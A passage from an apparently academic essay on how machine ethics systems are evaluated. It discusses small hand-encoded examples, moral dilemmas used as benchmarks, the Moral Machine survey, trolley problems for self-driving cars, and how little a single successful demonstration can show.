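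The lack of shared tasks does more to discourage larger work. A researcher who spends a year encoding a detailed hospital scenario cannot be sure that anyone else will use it, and will have no rival results to compare with. However, supplying shared tasks has not been enough to solve this, since many of the shared resources that Zhong and colleagues found in 2025 were not yet popular.

Publication habits may also contribute. Half of the systems in the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues had an informal evaluation or none but were still published, so editors and reviewers evidently accept single proofs of concept. The survey also found that papers usually focus on sketching an idea rather than implementing it completely. Researchers may stop at a prototype because a second prototype earns them more credit than a bigger test of the first, but there is no direct evidence for this, and the survey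 did not classify papers by funding or venue. One of Poszler's experts knew of no network or regular conference for researchers from the different disciplines involved. This is one person's impression, but it would help to explain why nobody had agreed on common tasks.

Many examples come from philosophy, where authors keep cases short to isolate one morally relevant difference, so programmers who borrow these cases start with small examples. Programmers also have an incentive to choose the cases that are easiest to put into numbers. One of the experts complained that everybody thinks of utilitarianism because it is simple to express in figures such as five and one, while an end-of-life decision in a hospital depends on arguments among doctors and relatives. Four of the twelve worried that researchers would concentrate on the principles they can program and neglect the rest. But philosophy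 explains the use of trolley problems better than it explains the small size of the examples, because examples from other sources are no larger. Ethan's designers based their scenarios on discussions with a navigator and a pilot, and the Andersons' driving cases involve ordinary mistakes at the wheel.

The last explanation is that few people have wanted to buy or use such systems. Eight of Poszler's experts said that companies had little demand for programmed ethics or resisted it. One had worked with practitioners who asked for ethical advice but objected to fixed steps and principles because they wanted to stay free and creative. Another said that no company was working on ethical decision mechanisms for cars. Companies were dealing with simpler matters, such as privacy and explainability, and two experts pointed out that products have to comply with the law but not with ethical guidelines.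 One said that systems with built-in ethical principles were "still in the labs". Five mentioned a shortage of people with the right skills and contacts, and three mentioned cost. However, seven thought that regulation or public pressure might soon push companies to consider ethics in their designs.

A customer could get researchers to build larger examples by paying for the encoding or by insisting on tests with realistic cases. One expert's team chose to study kidney transplants largely because kidney exchange programs already used computers. Systems built for a particular domain are also tested more often, which suggests that customers matter. But those systems also have experts who can supply right answers, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to customers and how much to agreement about the answers.

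The evidence suggests that hand encoding is the main reason each example has so few facts. The lack of customers and shared tasks probably explains why so few teams thought the work was worthwhile. Both explanations are needed, because a lone researcher could build a large example without a customer if encoding took little effort, and a hospital that badly wanted an ethical robot could hire people to do the encoding.

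### Is the field still too young?

A common defense of small examples is that every young field starts with them. Researchers first have to find out which questions they can answer, and a large experiment built on a confused idea would waste money. Zhong and colleagues call machine ethics a relatively new area that has developed mainly in the last 15 years.

Machine ethics is more than two decades old if counted from its first AAAI symposium in 2005, and Gips was already discussing how to program ethical theories in 1991. But years may be a poor measure of the field's age, because much of the work came much later. Of the 50 systems in the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, which covers papers up to 2018, 28 date from 2014 or later.

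If youth were the explanation, one would expect researchers to evaluate their systems better as the field grew older. The survey's tables make it possible to check this. They include no system from 2013, which is a convenient place to divide the list:

| Type of evaluation | Systems up to 2012 | Systems from 2014 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 7 (32%) | 9 (32%) |
| Proof | 3 (14%) | 6 (21%) |
| Informal | 7 (32%) | 7 (25%) |
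| None | 5 (23%) | 6 (21%) |
| Total | 22 | 28 |

The share of systems with a test did not change. Proofs became somewhat more common, but the numbers are so small that the increase could be due to chance. The table is only an indirect check, because it shows how authors evaluated their systems, not how large their examples were. Still, neither the table nor the 2025 survey, in which nearly half of the top-down papers had no evaluation, gives the defense much support.

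The defense of small systems is more convincing for a single project than for the whole field. Someone who invents a new moral logic in 2026 has as good a reason to try it first on a trolley problem as anyone had in 2006. A mature field would normally have a set of encoded scenarios and working programs for that person to move on to. Machine ethics has little shared code and few widely used tasks, so each new team working on a logic-based system starts from roughly the same place as the last one, and the examples can stay small as the field ages.

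## Can moral dilemmas test a machine's ethics?

Machine ethics has few shared tests, and well-known moral dilemmas look like an easy remedy. They are short, and researchers with very different systems can all try the same ones. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, by the computer scientist Vivek Nallur, describes simulated dilemmas as the field's most popular means of evaluation and lists four common ones:

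| Dilemma | Choice | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley problem | Let five people die, or divert the trolley and kill one | Disputed |
| Burning Room | Whether a robot should sacrifice itself to save an object | Depends on how much the owner values each |
| Cake or Death | Bake a cake or kill someone | Bake the cake |
| Lying dilemma | Whether a care robot may lie to a patient to get them to exercise | Disputed |

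Anyone scoring a machine's answers needs the last column, which is not part of Nallur's list. Cake or Death is the only dilemma for which everyone would accept the same answer in advance.

Nallur thinks dilemmas are popular because engineers feel a basic need for objective tests. A dilemma seems to provide one, because engineers can give the same dilemma to a rule-based program and a learning program. He concedes that the four dilemmas cover few areas of life and may reflect the biases of the technologists who chose them. More dilemmas would fix the narrow coverage, but he finds it harder to answer critics who think dilemmas are the wrong kind of test. He expects engineers to keep using them until someone proposes an alternative.

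### Three classes of dilemma

The fullest case for using dilemmas as tests is *Cake, death, and trolleys* (Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues, 2018), which came from a student project at the University of Bergen. The paper argues that some dilemmas can serve as benchmarks and sorts them into three classes.

Dilemmas from moral philosophy show where a theory goes wrong. In one, a surgeon can save five patients by killing a healthy person and transplanting the organs. A utilitarian who counts lives has to judge this case the same way as the trolley problem, yet far fewer people accept the result. Bjørgen and colleagues consider these dilemmas less interesting for benchmarks because nobody expects a machine to compare moral theories. Its developers will already have chosen a theory, or the machine will have learned some other way of telling right from wrong.

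Common-sense dilemmas, such as Cake or Death, are trivial for people but not for machines, because someone has to program or train a machine to choose baking over killing. These cases can therefore show whether a system is capable of the most basic moral distinctions.

Machine ethics dilemmas arise only when the decision-maker is artificial. Terrorists have driven trucks into crowds, and an automated system could prevent such attacks by taking control whenever there are people in front of the truck. But robbers could then stand in the road to stop any truck and overpower its driver. The system has to decide whether to take control when there are people ahead. Bjørgen and colleagues think its decision, and the facts it takes into account, would reveal something about its moral reasoning even if the manufacturer kept the software secret.

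That last use does not require a correct answer. If a machine diverts the trolley and also approves of the surgeon's plan, it probably counts lives and little else, which is worth knowing whether or not counting lives is right. The trolley dilemma alone would not reveal this, since many theories permit diverting the trolley.

The group also built DilemmaZ, an online repository where researchers could look up, add and download dilemmas. Each entry had room for a description in ordinary language and for formal versions, so one team could reuse another's encoding. This was a sensible way to reduce the work of encoding dilemmas by hand. But a benchmark also needs a scoring rule, and none of the nine fields in an entry was labeled as the correct answer.

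Their own worked example shows how much a shared encoding can settle. In the Tunnel dilemma, which comes from Jason Millar, a self-driving car carries a passenger named Sarah toward a narrow tunnel. A child has tripped at the entrance, and the car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill Sarah. Bjørgen and colleagues mark each option with a 1 for every morally relevant feature it has. Four of their eight features apply:

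| | Harms the owner or user | Harms another person | Damages property | Violates the user's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Swerve | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A program that counted violations would find two for driving straight and three for swerving, so it would hit the child, with the damage to the wall as the deciding factor. Bjørgen and colleagues do not propose such a rule or claim that their representation is the best one. Still, anyone who used this entry would be accepting its judgment that damage to a wall belongs in the same list as the loss of a life.

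There is little sign that other researchers adopted the repository. Bjørgen and colleagues warned that it would depend on contributions from a small community and need a moderator to remove duplicates and badly described cases. The University of Liverpool's data archive holds a copy, *DilemmaZ* (Bjorgen, Madsen and colleagues, 2017), and lists no changes to it since receiving it on 4 January 2018, though the live site may have changed after that. Nallur wrote two years later that the field had no generally accepted test cases.

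### LaCroix's objection

The philosopher Travis LaCroix thinks a larger collection of dilemmas would not help. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), he calls using dilemmas as benchmarks a category mistake, because dilemmas and benchmarks serve different purposes.

A philosopher who uses a thought experiment describes a scenario, considers what to think about it, and draws a conclusion about something else. Foot was writing about abortion, but people have fewer fixed opinions about trolleys, so a trolley case let her examine the moral structure of the problem without starting the usual argument. The philosopher changes one detail at a time until people's intuitions change, then looks for an explanation. Foot's explanation was that duties not to harm people are generally stronger than duties to help them. In LaCroix's view, such an exercise can show at most that if people have certain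 intuitions, a particular explanation accounts for them.

An image classifier that scores 85% on a benchmark has matched the dataset's labels for 85% of the pictures. That score is meaningful because there is a fact about whether a picture shows an apple. Scoring a machine on the trolley problem in the same way requires a correct answer, and LaCroix argues that there isn't one, because a dilemma is difficult by design. Researchers who want a score therefore need a substitute, which is usually what most people say in a survey. The score then measures how closely the machine agrees with the average respondent, which is a sociological fact, but a company could use it to advertise a car as ethical.

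One could reply that there may be no moral facts, in which case public opinion is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts that a survey would then be the right tool for measuring social acceptability, but he objects that researchers often believe, and tell others, that they are measuring something else.

LaCroix's objection is convincing for the trolley problem but too broad, because some of philosophy's cases have an answer that nearly everyone accepts. The surgeon case is useful against utilitarianism because almost nobody thinks the surgeon may kill the healthy person, and a hospital robot that disagreed would fail a reasonable test. Cake or Death has an agreed answer too. LaCroix cites Bjørgen and colleagues as an example of the mistake, although they had already ranked philosophy's dilemmas below the other two classes. They were not entirely consistent, since they write in their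 conclusion that philosophy's dilemmas can showcase a system's advanced abilities.

Cases with agreed answers are a weak test because they are easy. A machine that refuses to kill people for their organs avoids a terrible mistake, but a machine that refuses to do anything would avoid it too. Distinguishing good judgment from mere caution requires harder cases, which lack agreed answers.

### The Moral Machine as an answer key

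The Moral Machine experiment is the largest attempt to collect people's answers to moral dilemmas. Edmond Awad and colleagues built a website that showed visitors cartoon-like pictures of a self-driving car about to crash and asked them to choose between two outcomes. The site had gathered nearly 40 million decisions by the time the results came out in 2018. The scenarios varied nine factors, including whether the victims were young or old, people or pets, and crossing legally or not. Worldwide, respondents tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old.

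Awad has said that the original purpose was only to describe what people prefer. But he and two co-authors worked with Ritesh Noothigattu on a voting system, published in 2018, that uses the data to make decisions. The system uses each person's answers to estimate how much weight they give to each feature of a crash, averages these weights into a single model of society's preferences, and applies the model to new dilemmas. Noothigattu and colleagues used answers from 1.3 million people and presented the system as a way to automate ethical decisions without agreed moral principles.

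A system that combines people's survey answers still contains a moral choice. In an invented example, three voters consider a car that can spare either one pedestrian crossing legally or two jaywalkers. All three value the legal pedestrian at 1. Two of them value each jaywalker at 0.6, and the third values each at 0. The first two would spare the jaywalkers, since 1.2 is more than 1, so the jaywalkers win a majority vote. But the average value of a jaywalker is 0.4, so a system that averages the values would count the pair as 0.8 and spare the legal pedestrian. Someone has to decide whether to count votes or average values, and the survey data can't determine which to use.

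LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, raise further problems with the Moral Machine as a benchmark. What people say they would do does not establish what a car ought to do, and manufacturers have a commercial reason to protect passengers, who are their customers. Earlier research by the Moral Machine team, recounted by Nyholm (2023) in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, found the same conflict in the public. People wanted other people's cars to minimize total harm but their own car to save whoever was riding in it. An answer key based on surveys would therefore depend on which question the researchers asked. It would also depend on where they asked it, because countries differed in how strongly respondents favored the young and how much they held jaywalking against someone.

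Awad and colleagues defend the surveys on practical grounds. Self-driving cars may save many lives, but only if people agree to use them, and people may refuse if they find the cars' behavior in a crash unacceptable. This gives manufacturers a good reason to learn what the public thinks, but not to treat public opinion as correct. The philosopher John Harris, whose criticism Nyholm also describes, objects that a society should settle questions of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation rather than gut reactions to cartoons.

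### Do people do what they say?

Survey answers may also be a poor guide to how respondents would act. Psychologists had relied on trolley cases for years before engineers did, and some had begun to doubt them. Christopher Bauman and colleagues (2014) argued in *Revisiting External Validity* that people often find the cases funny rather than sobering, that the situations are unlike the moral problems of ordinary life, and that they may not set off the same psychological processes as those problems.

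LaCroix and Luccioni note in a footnote that questionnaire answers may differ from behavior, and cite an experiment by the psychologists Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), participants faced two cages, one with five live mice and one with a single mouse. A machine was about to give the five a painful but nonlethal electric shock, and participants could press a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know that. Another group only read about the situation and said what they would do.

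| | Pressed the button, or said they would | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Real mice | 84% | 16% |
| Hypothetical mice | 66% | 34% |

People were about twice as likely not to press the button in the hypothetical version. Participants had also answered a set of traditional dilemmas about human lives, and their answers did not predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict some of what they felt and thought while deciding, such as how uncomfortable they were.

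The comparison between the two groups is fairly direct evidence that imagining this choice differs from making it. The failure to predict individual behavior is harder to interpret. Because 84% of people pressed the button, there was little variation to predict, and someone may reasonably treat a brief shock to a mouse differently from the death of a person. In a 2019 reply, *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene pointed to other studies in which answers to dilemmas were related to real behavior, and argued that dilemmas are mainly valuable for revealing how people think. That defense is close to LaCroix's view of what dilemmas are for, and it doesn't support judging machines by people's answers.

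Real behavior would not make a proper answer key either, because if 84% of people press a button, that does not show that they should. But the experiment weakens the claim that a survey captures what the public would accept, since some people might change their minds when they see a real car do what they had chosen on a screen.

### Is every moral benchmark impossible?

LaCroix and Luccioni argue that nobody can benchmark ethics, whether with dilemmas or any other test. A benchmark presupposes a ground truth, and philosophers disagree about whether morality has one. Some think moral statements express attitudes and are neither true nor false, and others think they are all false. Researchers who build a moral benchmark take sides in this dispute, usually without noticing. Ordinary benchmarks also contain wrong labels, about 3.3% on average in some widely used datasets. But anyone can correct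 the label on a picture of an apple by looking at the picture, and there is no similar way to check the label on a trolley case.

Their other argument applies even if there are moral facts. The number of unusual situations is unlimited, so no dataset can include them all. Failure in an unfamiliar situation is more serious for a machine that makes moral decisions than for a chess program, because the machine may hurt someone rather than lose a game.

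This second argument shows that a good score is no guarantee, but that is also true of image recognition benchmarks, and it does not make a moral benchmark impossible. The argument about ground truth is stronger, but it only rules out benchmarks that claim to measure ethics as such. A test can compare a machine with a stated standard, such as a hospital's rules on consent, without assuming that the rules are true. McLaren did something similar when he compared his program's output with the judgments of an engineering society's ethics board. LaCroix and Luccioni's own recommendation points towards tests of this kind. They want researchers to talk about values instead of ethics, because researchers then have to say whose values they mean.

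LaCroix accepts that dilemmas can help machine ethics researchers find out which feature of a situation changes people's intuitions, and that surveys about dilemmas can measure social acceptability. His conditions are that any substitute measure represents what researchers want to measure, and that they know it is a substitute.

### Self-driving cars and the trolley

Philosophers have argued most about dilemmas involving self-driving cars, which seem closest to the runaway trolley case. The simplest objection is that crashes that pose such a dilemma hardly ever happen. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) calls the necessary combination of circumstances "vanishingly unlikely" and notes that trolley-like collisions never appear in the news. By contrast, ordinary fatal crashes are common. About 40,200 people died on American roads in 2016,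 and most fatal crashes involve driver error such as drinking or texting.

A more technical version holds that the car would not really face a dilemma. According to *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, research on vehicle dynamics shows that the best response in all such cases is the car's best emergency stop. As a rough example, a car traveling at 50 kilometers per hour (13.9 meters per second) brakes at 8 meters per second squared for a child 10 meters ahead. It reaches the child at √(13.9² − 2 × 8 × 10), or about 5.8 meters per second (21 kilometers per hour). The child may be injured but will probably survive. The Tunnel dilemma rules out this outcome by stipulating that hitting the child means killing the child.

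Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, think a car must be ready for unavoidable collisions, but that programming it differs from the trolley problem in three ways. The person at the trolley switch has to decide alone and at once, whereas engineers, lawyers, ethicists and citizens can plan a car's behavior together in advance and consider anything they think relevant. Trolley cases leave out moral and legal responsibility, which will matter a great deal to everyone involved in a real crash. Trolley cases also have certain outcomes, unlike real crashes.

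One example of the problem of risk is a truck that veers toward a self-driving car carrying five passengers. The car can save them only by swerving onto the sidewalk, where an elderly man is walking. This would be a trolley case if the outcomes were certain, but the car has to act without information about how much the truck weighs, whether its driver will brake, how slippery the road is, whether the passengers are wearing seat belts, or whether the man will jump aside. Many people who would reject swerving if it were certain to kill the man might accept a 1% chance of killing him.

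Keeling replies to these and other objections in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019). He first grants, for the sake of argument, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's point that a car slow enough to choose whom to hit could probably avoid the crash, while one too fast to avoid it probably has too little control to choose. Keeling argues that even if trolley cases never occur, they can be relevant in the way that the ideal gas law is relevant to real gases. No gas is ideal, but the law still describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in a wide range of cases.

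Keeling's example is the claim that a car's main safety goal should be to avoid harm. If only the amount of harm mattered, a surgeon would have to kill one patient to save five. Keeling also imagines a traffic case in which a motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd. A self-driving car could save the crowd by ramming the motorcyclist, which would kill him. Most people would not think the car has to do this. Something besides the amount of harm must therefore matter, perhaps the difference between killing people and letting them die.

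On risk, Keeling points out that even a car dealing in probabilities needs to know what it is trying to achieve. In standard decision theory, it would choose the action with the highest value of

Σ cr(ωᵢ)u(xᵢ)

where cr(ωᵢ) is its degree of belief that the world is in state ωᵢ, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of what the action would lead to in that state. Trolley cases help to determine u, the part that comes before any calculation of risk.

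In the truck example, suppose that staying in the lane would certainly kill all five passengers, and that killing the pedestrian counts as much as letting k people die. If swerving kills him with probability p, its expected harm is pk, while the harm of staying is 5. With k = 20, swerving is wrong if he is certain to die, since 20 is more than 5, but right if the chance is 10%, since 2 is less than 5. The change of mind that Nyholm and Smids describe therefore fits Keeling's formula. But the judgment that swerving is wrong when he is certain to die shows only that k is greater than 5. With k = 60, swerving would be wrong even at 10%, since 6 is more than 5, and engineers cannot tell from the certain case whether k is 20 or 60.

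Himmelreich has two more objections. The first is that trolley cases suit a car that follows explicit rules, whereas engineers increasingly use neural networks. The second is that trolley cases elicit an individual's moral answer, when society needs a political compromise. Keeling agrees that a solution needs broad public acceptance, but he thinks acceptance is not enough, because the public could agree on something immoral. He concedes much of the engineering objection. Some philosophers have designed algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the permitted actions, and Keeling considers Himmelreich's objection decisive against these, partly because no car would know each person's chances of survival. He wants trolley cases to inform the people who design the car and does not expect the car to solve them, so his defense does not extend to using them as a driving test.

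The gas law comparison also has a weakness, because nobody can measure the moral value of a real crash the way engineers can measure a real gas to find out when the law stops working. The only check on a principle drawn from trolley cases is more moral judgment. Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, doubts that the judgments behind these principles are reliable. He agrees with Keeling that a sound principle behind our trolley intuitions would probably matter for cars too. But philosophers have searched for one for decades without agreeing, and some of the intuitions look arbitrary. Most people think it wrong to push a heavy man off a bridge to stop the trolley but permissible to drop him onto the track with a switch that opens a trapdoor, and it is hard to imagine a good moral reason for the difference.

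Königs concludes that people should distrust their intuitions about particular crashes, including those the Moral Machine collected, and rely on more general judgments. One such judgment is that people in cars should not shift risk onto pedestrians and cyclists, who have chosen a less dangerous way to travel. Another is that it is worse to kill someone sitting in a sidewalk café than someone who has chosen to take part in traffic. He admits that these judgments are still disputable, and they can conflict.

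Critics and defenders of the comparison have since moved closer together. Nyholm now thinks it is almost certain to be useful, either because the trolley problem raises issues that matter for cars or because listing the differences shows which issues do matter. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, uses the methods of the trolley literature to argue that a car should not swerve if that would put other people at risk, even if it is right to divert the trolley. On his view, a machine that applied the standard trolley answer on the road would do the wrong thing, and a benchmark that rewarded that answer would mark the mistake as correct.

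## What does success on a small example entitle researchers to claim?

When a program gets a dilemma right, its authors could conclude that they have written a working program, that machines can make ethical decisions, or something in between. These conclusions need very different amounts of evidence. Take a robot described by Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*. It was a small humanoid NAO that dealt with reminders to take medication, and they believed it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. Its designers could make at least six claims about it, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

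| Claim | Evidence it needs | What one successful demonstration adds |
|---|---|---|
| The design can be built | A robot that runs | Everything needed |
| It does what its designers specified | A proof, or tests across the whole range of inputs | Confirmation for one input |
| It handles new cases in the same encoding | Held-out cases, with answers from people outside the project | Nothing, if the designers built the robot around that case |
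| It handles new situations in the same domain | Situations that outsiders choose, encoded by people who do not know the expected answer | Very little |
| The method carries over to other domains | The same tests again in each domain | Nothing |
| It behaves acceptably in use | A record of successes and failures from supervised use | Almost nothing |

One machine that chooses an action by weighing duties is enough to establish the first claim. That claim is not trivial, because it disproves the view that no machine could ever do this.

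The hardest step is going from new cases to new situations. A new case for the pill robot is another combination of numbers, such as a pill that does some harm if the resident takes it six hours late. A new situation might be a resident who insists that she has already taken the pill. Someone then has to work out which numbers describe her, if any do, and a test that starts from the numbers leaves out that work.

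A system can also meet the last condition without meeting the one before it. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973), a review of AI research for Britain's Science Research Council, gave the example of an automatic landing system for aircraft. The regulator had certified it after demanding evidence that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. The system could only land aircraft, which was all anyone needed it to do.

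### What one failure can refute

Small examples are much better at refuting claims than at supporting them. If someone claims that a design always protects people from harm, one failure refutes the claim, however artificial the example. Winfield's robot rescued a single stand-in for a person every time, but when there were two, it often turned back and forth between them until it was too late to save either. This refutes the claim that such a robot rescues someone whenever it has time, no matter how often it succeeds with one.

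A more modest claim, such as that the robot usually rescues someone, could still be true despite the failure. Winfield's team had started both stand-ins at the same distance from the hole, which made a tie likely. In a real corridor, one person would often be nearer, so the robot might dither less.

When a small example fails, it can also be unclear whether the fault lies in the moral theory or in how it was encoded. The MedEthEx training cases, for example, ruled out fixed weights for duties, but only on the scale the team had chosen. Before blaming the theory, researchers therefore have to check whether a reasonable change to the encoding would remove the failure.

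### Who supplied the moral judgment?

The pill robot relied on an overseer to tell it how much a missed dose mattered. The overseer entered the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do (none, some or considerable), and the number of hours until that harm would occur. The overseer also entered the pill's greatest benefit and the number of hours until the resident would lose it. From these entries, the robot calculated how strongly each duty counted as time passed.

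Much of this is medical information that a robot has to get from an outside source. But choosing a three-step scale for harm, and deciding how each step compares with a resident's wish to be left alone, are moral judgments. If one nurse calls the harm "considerable" and another calls it "some", the robot may persist with one resident and give way to another who takes the same pill. A successful demonstration shows that the robot can work out what follows from these judgments, but it is no evidence that the robot could have made them.

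The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned in 1976 about labels that hide this difference. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his complaint about researchers who name a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, from Read the Sequences, quotes another of his examples, in which a program records happiness as a kind of STATE-OF-MIND. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program records only that happiness is a kind of G1073.

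GenEth's driving principle can be put through the same test. With its five features renamed F1 to F5, it prefers one action to another if any of these conditions holds for the differences between them:

- F2 ≥ 1
- F1 ≥ 1
- F5 ≥ 1
- F4 ≥ 1 and F5 ≥ −1
- F2, F3, F4 and F5 are all ≥ −1

The algorithm that found these thresholds is still impressive, because the thresholds separate six lists of numbers from their mirror images. But the lists could just as easily record which of two wines a critic prefers. They concern harm and autonomy only because people used those words when they chose the numbers. Renaming the numbers does not affect the claim that GenEth finds a rule that fits its cases, but it removes most of the appeal of the claim that GenEth can handle a new situation on the road.

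Mitchell extends McDermott's warning to benchmarks named after the skills that researchers hope they measure. There is now some evidence that these names can mislead. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Safety benchmarks that supposedly measured the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. One well-known test of social bias, scored by accuracy, ranked the models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. A benchmark's name alone therefore cannot support a claim about what a good score shows. Weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad, though, since two teams may reasonably mean different things by "bias".

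### Many rules fit the same six cases

Even if every number in an encoding is right, a few cases don't determine which rule to draw from them. The Andersons rejected fixed weights because of the medical dilemma, yet fixed weights fit all six of GenEth's driving cases. The two sets of weights below are invented for illustration. With either set, the first of two actions is preferred if the weighted sum of the differences between them is above zero.

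| Weights | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm | Total for taking control from a driver who swerves around a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −6 |
| Second set | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Both sets give the right answer in all six training cases. In the case of the swerving driver, which was not among the six, the first set leaves the driver in control and the second steers the car back toward the pedestrian. Even a collision weight of −5, which would reward crashing, would fit the six training cases, because only the bale-of-hay case involves a difference in collisions, and the difference in harm there outweighs it.

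Anderson and Anderson report that a decision tree, another standard way of learning rules, produces a different rule from GenEth's when given the same cases. They preferred GenEth's rule because it covers more untested cases and is easier to read. Those are sensible reasons for choosing a tool, but they are not evidence that the rule is right about the extra cases. GenEth's rule covers so many cases partly because, given two actions, it often ranks each above the other.

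To choose between rules, researchers need to find a case where the rules give different answers and ask people about it. GenEth's help function suggests what type of case might refine the principle. One well-chosen case can eliminate more rules than a hundred cases that resemble each other, so the number of training cases doesn't reliably show how firmly they support a rule. This is much less of a problem for MedEthEx, because its dilemma has only 18 possible cases.

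### Do moral reasons add up?

Philosophers often test whether a feature matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. In a pair by James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and watches him die. The two men's conduct seems equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

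Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that arguments that generalize from one pair of cases assume that each feature contributes separately and that the contributions add up. If so, a feature that makes no difference in one pair makes no difference anywhere. But features may combine in other ways. Suppose a program scores killing at −10 and letting die at −4, then multiplies the score by 1 if the victim is innocent and by 0 if the victim is a murderous attacker. A researcher who tests the program only on attackers will get 0 both times and may wrongly conclude that the difference between killing and letting die never affects its output.

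The number of cases a test needs depends on how the features combine. With ten yes-or-no features whose effects simply add up, a researcher has 11 numbers to determine, one for the starting point and one for each feature. If pairs of features can also interact, there are 56. If any combination can have its own effect, there are 1,024, one for every possible case. A handful of examples may be enough to determine the 11 numbers but is far too few to determine the 1,024.

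GenEth's clauses allow some interaction between duties. For example, they can make speeding a reason to take control except when the driver may be saving a life. But every condition in a clause sets a minimum, so a preferable action can never stop being preferable because it does better on a duty. GenEth therefore cannot represent a feature that counts in favor of an action in one case and against it in another.

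Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, thinks that moral reasons work this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* says that particularists regard moral principles as "at best crutches", while generalists think that rational moral judgment depends on them. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, gives the example of pleasure, which is often good but not when it comes from watching someone else suffer. If Dancy is right, a feature's role in six cases may be a poor guide to its role in the seventh.

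W. D. Ross, whose theory the Andersons build on, would not have accepted their goal of a general decision principle either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, he believed in general principles about prima facie duties but saw no use in exceptionless principles about what to do all things considered.

Generalists reply that a feature which seems to change direction is just badly described. The philosopher Schwarz discusses a similar puzzle, in which happiness seems good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. He suggests that the difference is whether people get what they deserve, so desert belongs on the list of things that matter. He treats the idea that values add up as a "regulative structural constraint", a rule for organizing our thoughts about value, so an apparent exception is a reason to revise the list.

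The Andersons similarly reply that when cases conflict, the ethicist adds a feature or widens a scale. An ethicist could, for example, enter cruel pleasure as a separate feature. This is a good way to improve a principle, but it makes a perfect fit less impressive, because enough new features could make any set of verdicts consistent. The repair also depends on someone entering the troublesome case, and a robot in a corridor cannot detect that its list lacks a feature.

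The dispute between Dancy and the generalists matters less than one might expect to a researcher with six cases, because both sides should expect later cases to force changes. They disagree about whether the changes would ever end, and the researcher cannot settle that with six cases.

The Andersons also hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists lack a consensus, and they expect more agreement about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another. When disagreement in their test was greatest over refused treatment, they replied that nobody was likely to use a machine for such a sensitive decision. Narrowing the domain is a legitimate way to make a claim easier to support, but the machine or someone supervising it must then be able to recognize when a situation is outside the area of agreement. For example, a routine pill reminder can become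 a dispute about refused treatment if the resident refuses the pill.

They are less cautious about their method as a whole, calling it a "comprehensive, extensible, domain-independent paradigm". They had used GenEth in four domains, which is evidence that ethicists can use the same procedure to write principles for different purposes. Each domain still needed its own features and cases, so the success of a principle for driving is no reason to trust the one for search and rescue.

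### How many successes are enough?

Statistics can put a number on what a series of successes shows. If a system fails in a proportion p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher than this, a perfect record would occur less than 5% of the time.

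| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 28 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single success is compatible with almost any failure rate. Only 11 of the 28 questions in GenEth's test were held out of training, so even if the ethicists had agreed with its principle on all 11, the principle could still have been wrong in nearly a quarter of cases. Asking more ethicists the same 11 questions would give a better idea of the right answers but would not add any cases.

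The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and appear in the test as often as they do in use. Authors who invent their own cases seldom meet either condition. Running a program 3,000 times on the same trolley problem tests only one case, and an author who fixes the program after every failure will always end up with a perfect record.

Winfield's robot shows how large the error can be. Suppose a team ran it through 3,000 varied rescues of one person without a failure, which would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.1%. Suppose also that 5% of emergencies in use involve two people. In the two-person trials, the robot saved neither of them 42% of the time. If that rate held, the robot would save nobody in about 2.1% of all emergencies, roughly 20 times the upper bound.

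Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. To show that an aircraft landing system fails less than once in ten million landings, the formula requires about 30 million landings without a failure, which would take 82 years at 1,000 a day. Engineers also have to analyze how the system works and how its parts can fail. That analysis is easier for a radio-guided autopilot than for a machine that has to judge whether a refusal is autonomous.

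### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers every case in a model rather than a sample. The designers of Ethan, the agent that controls an unmanned aircraft, checked it against its ranking of ethical concerns in all 54 states of their model. This left no untested state in the model where Ethan might break the ranking, which no number of trial flights could have established.

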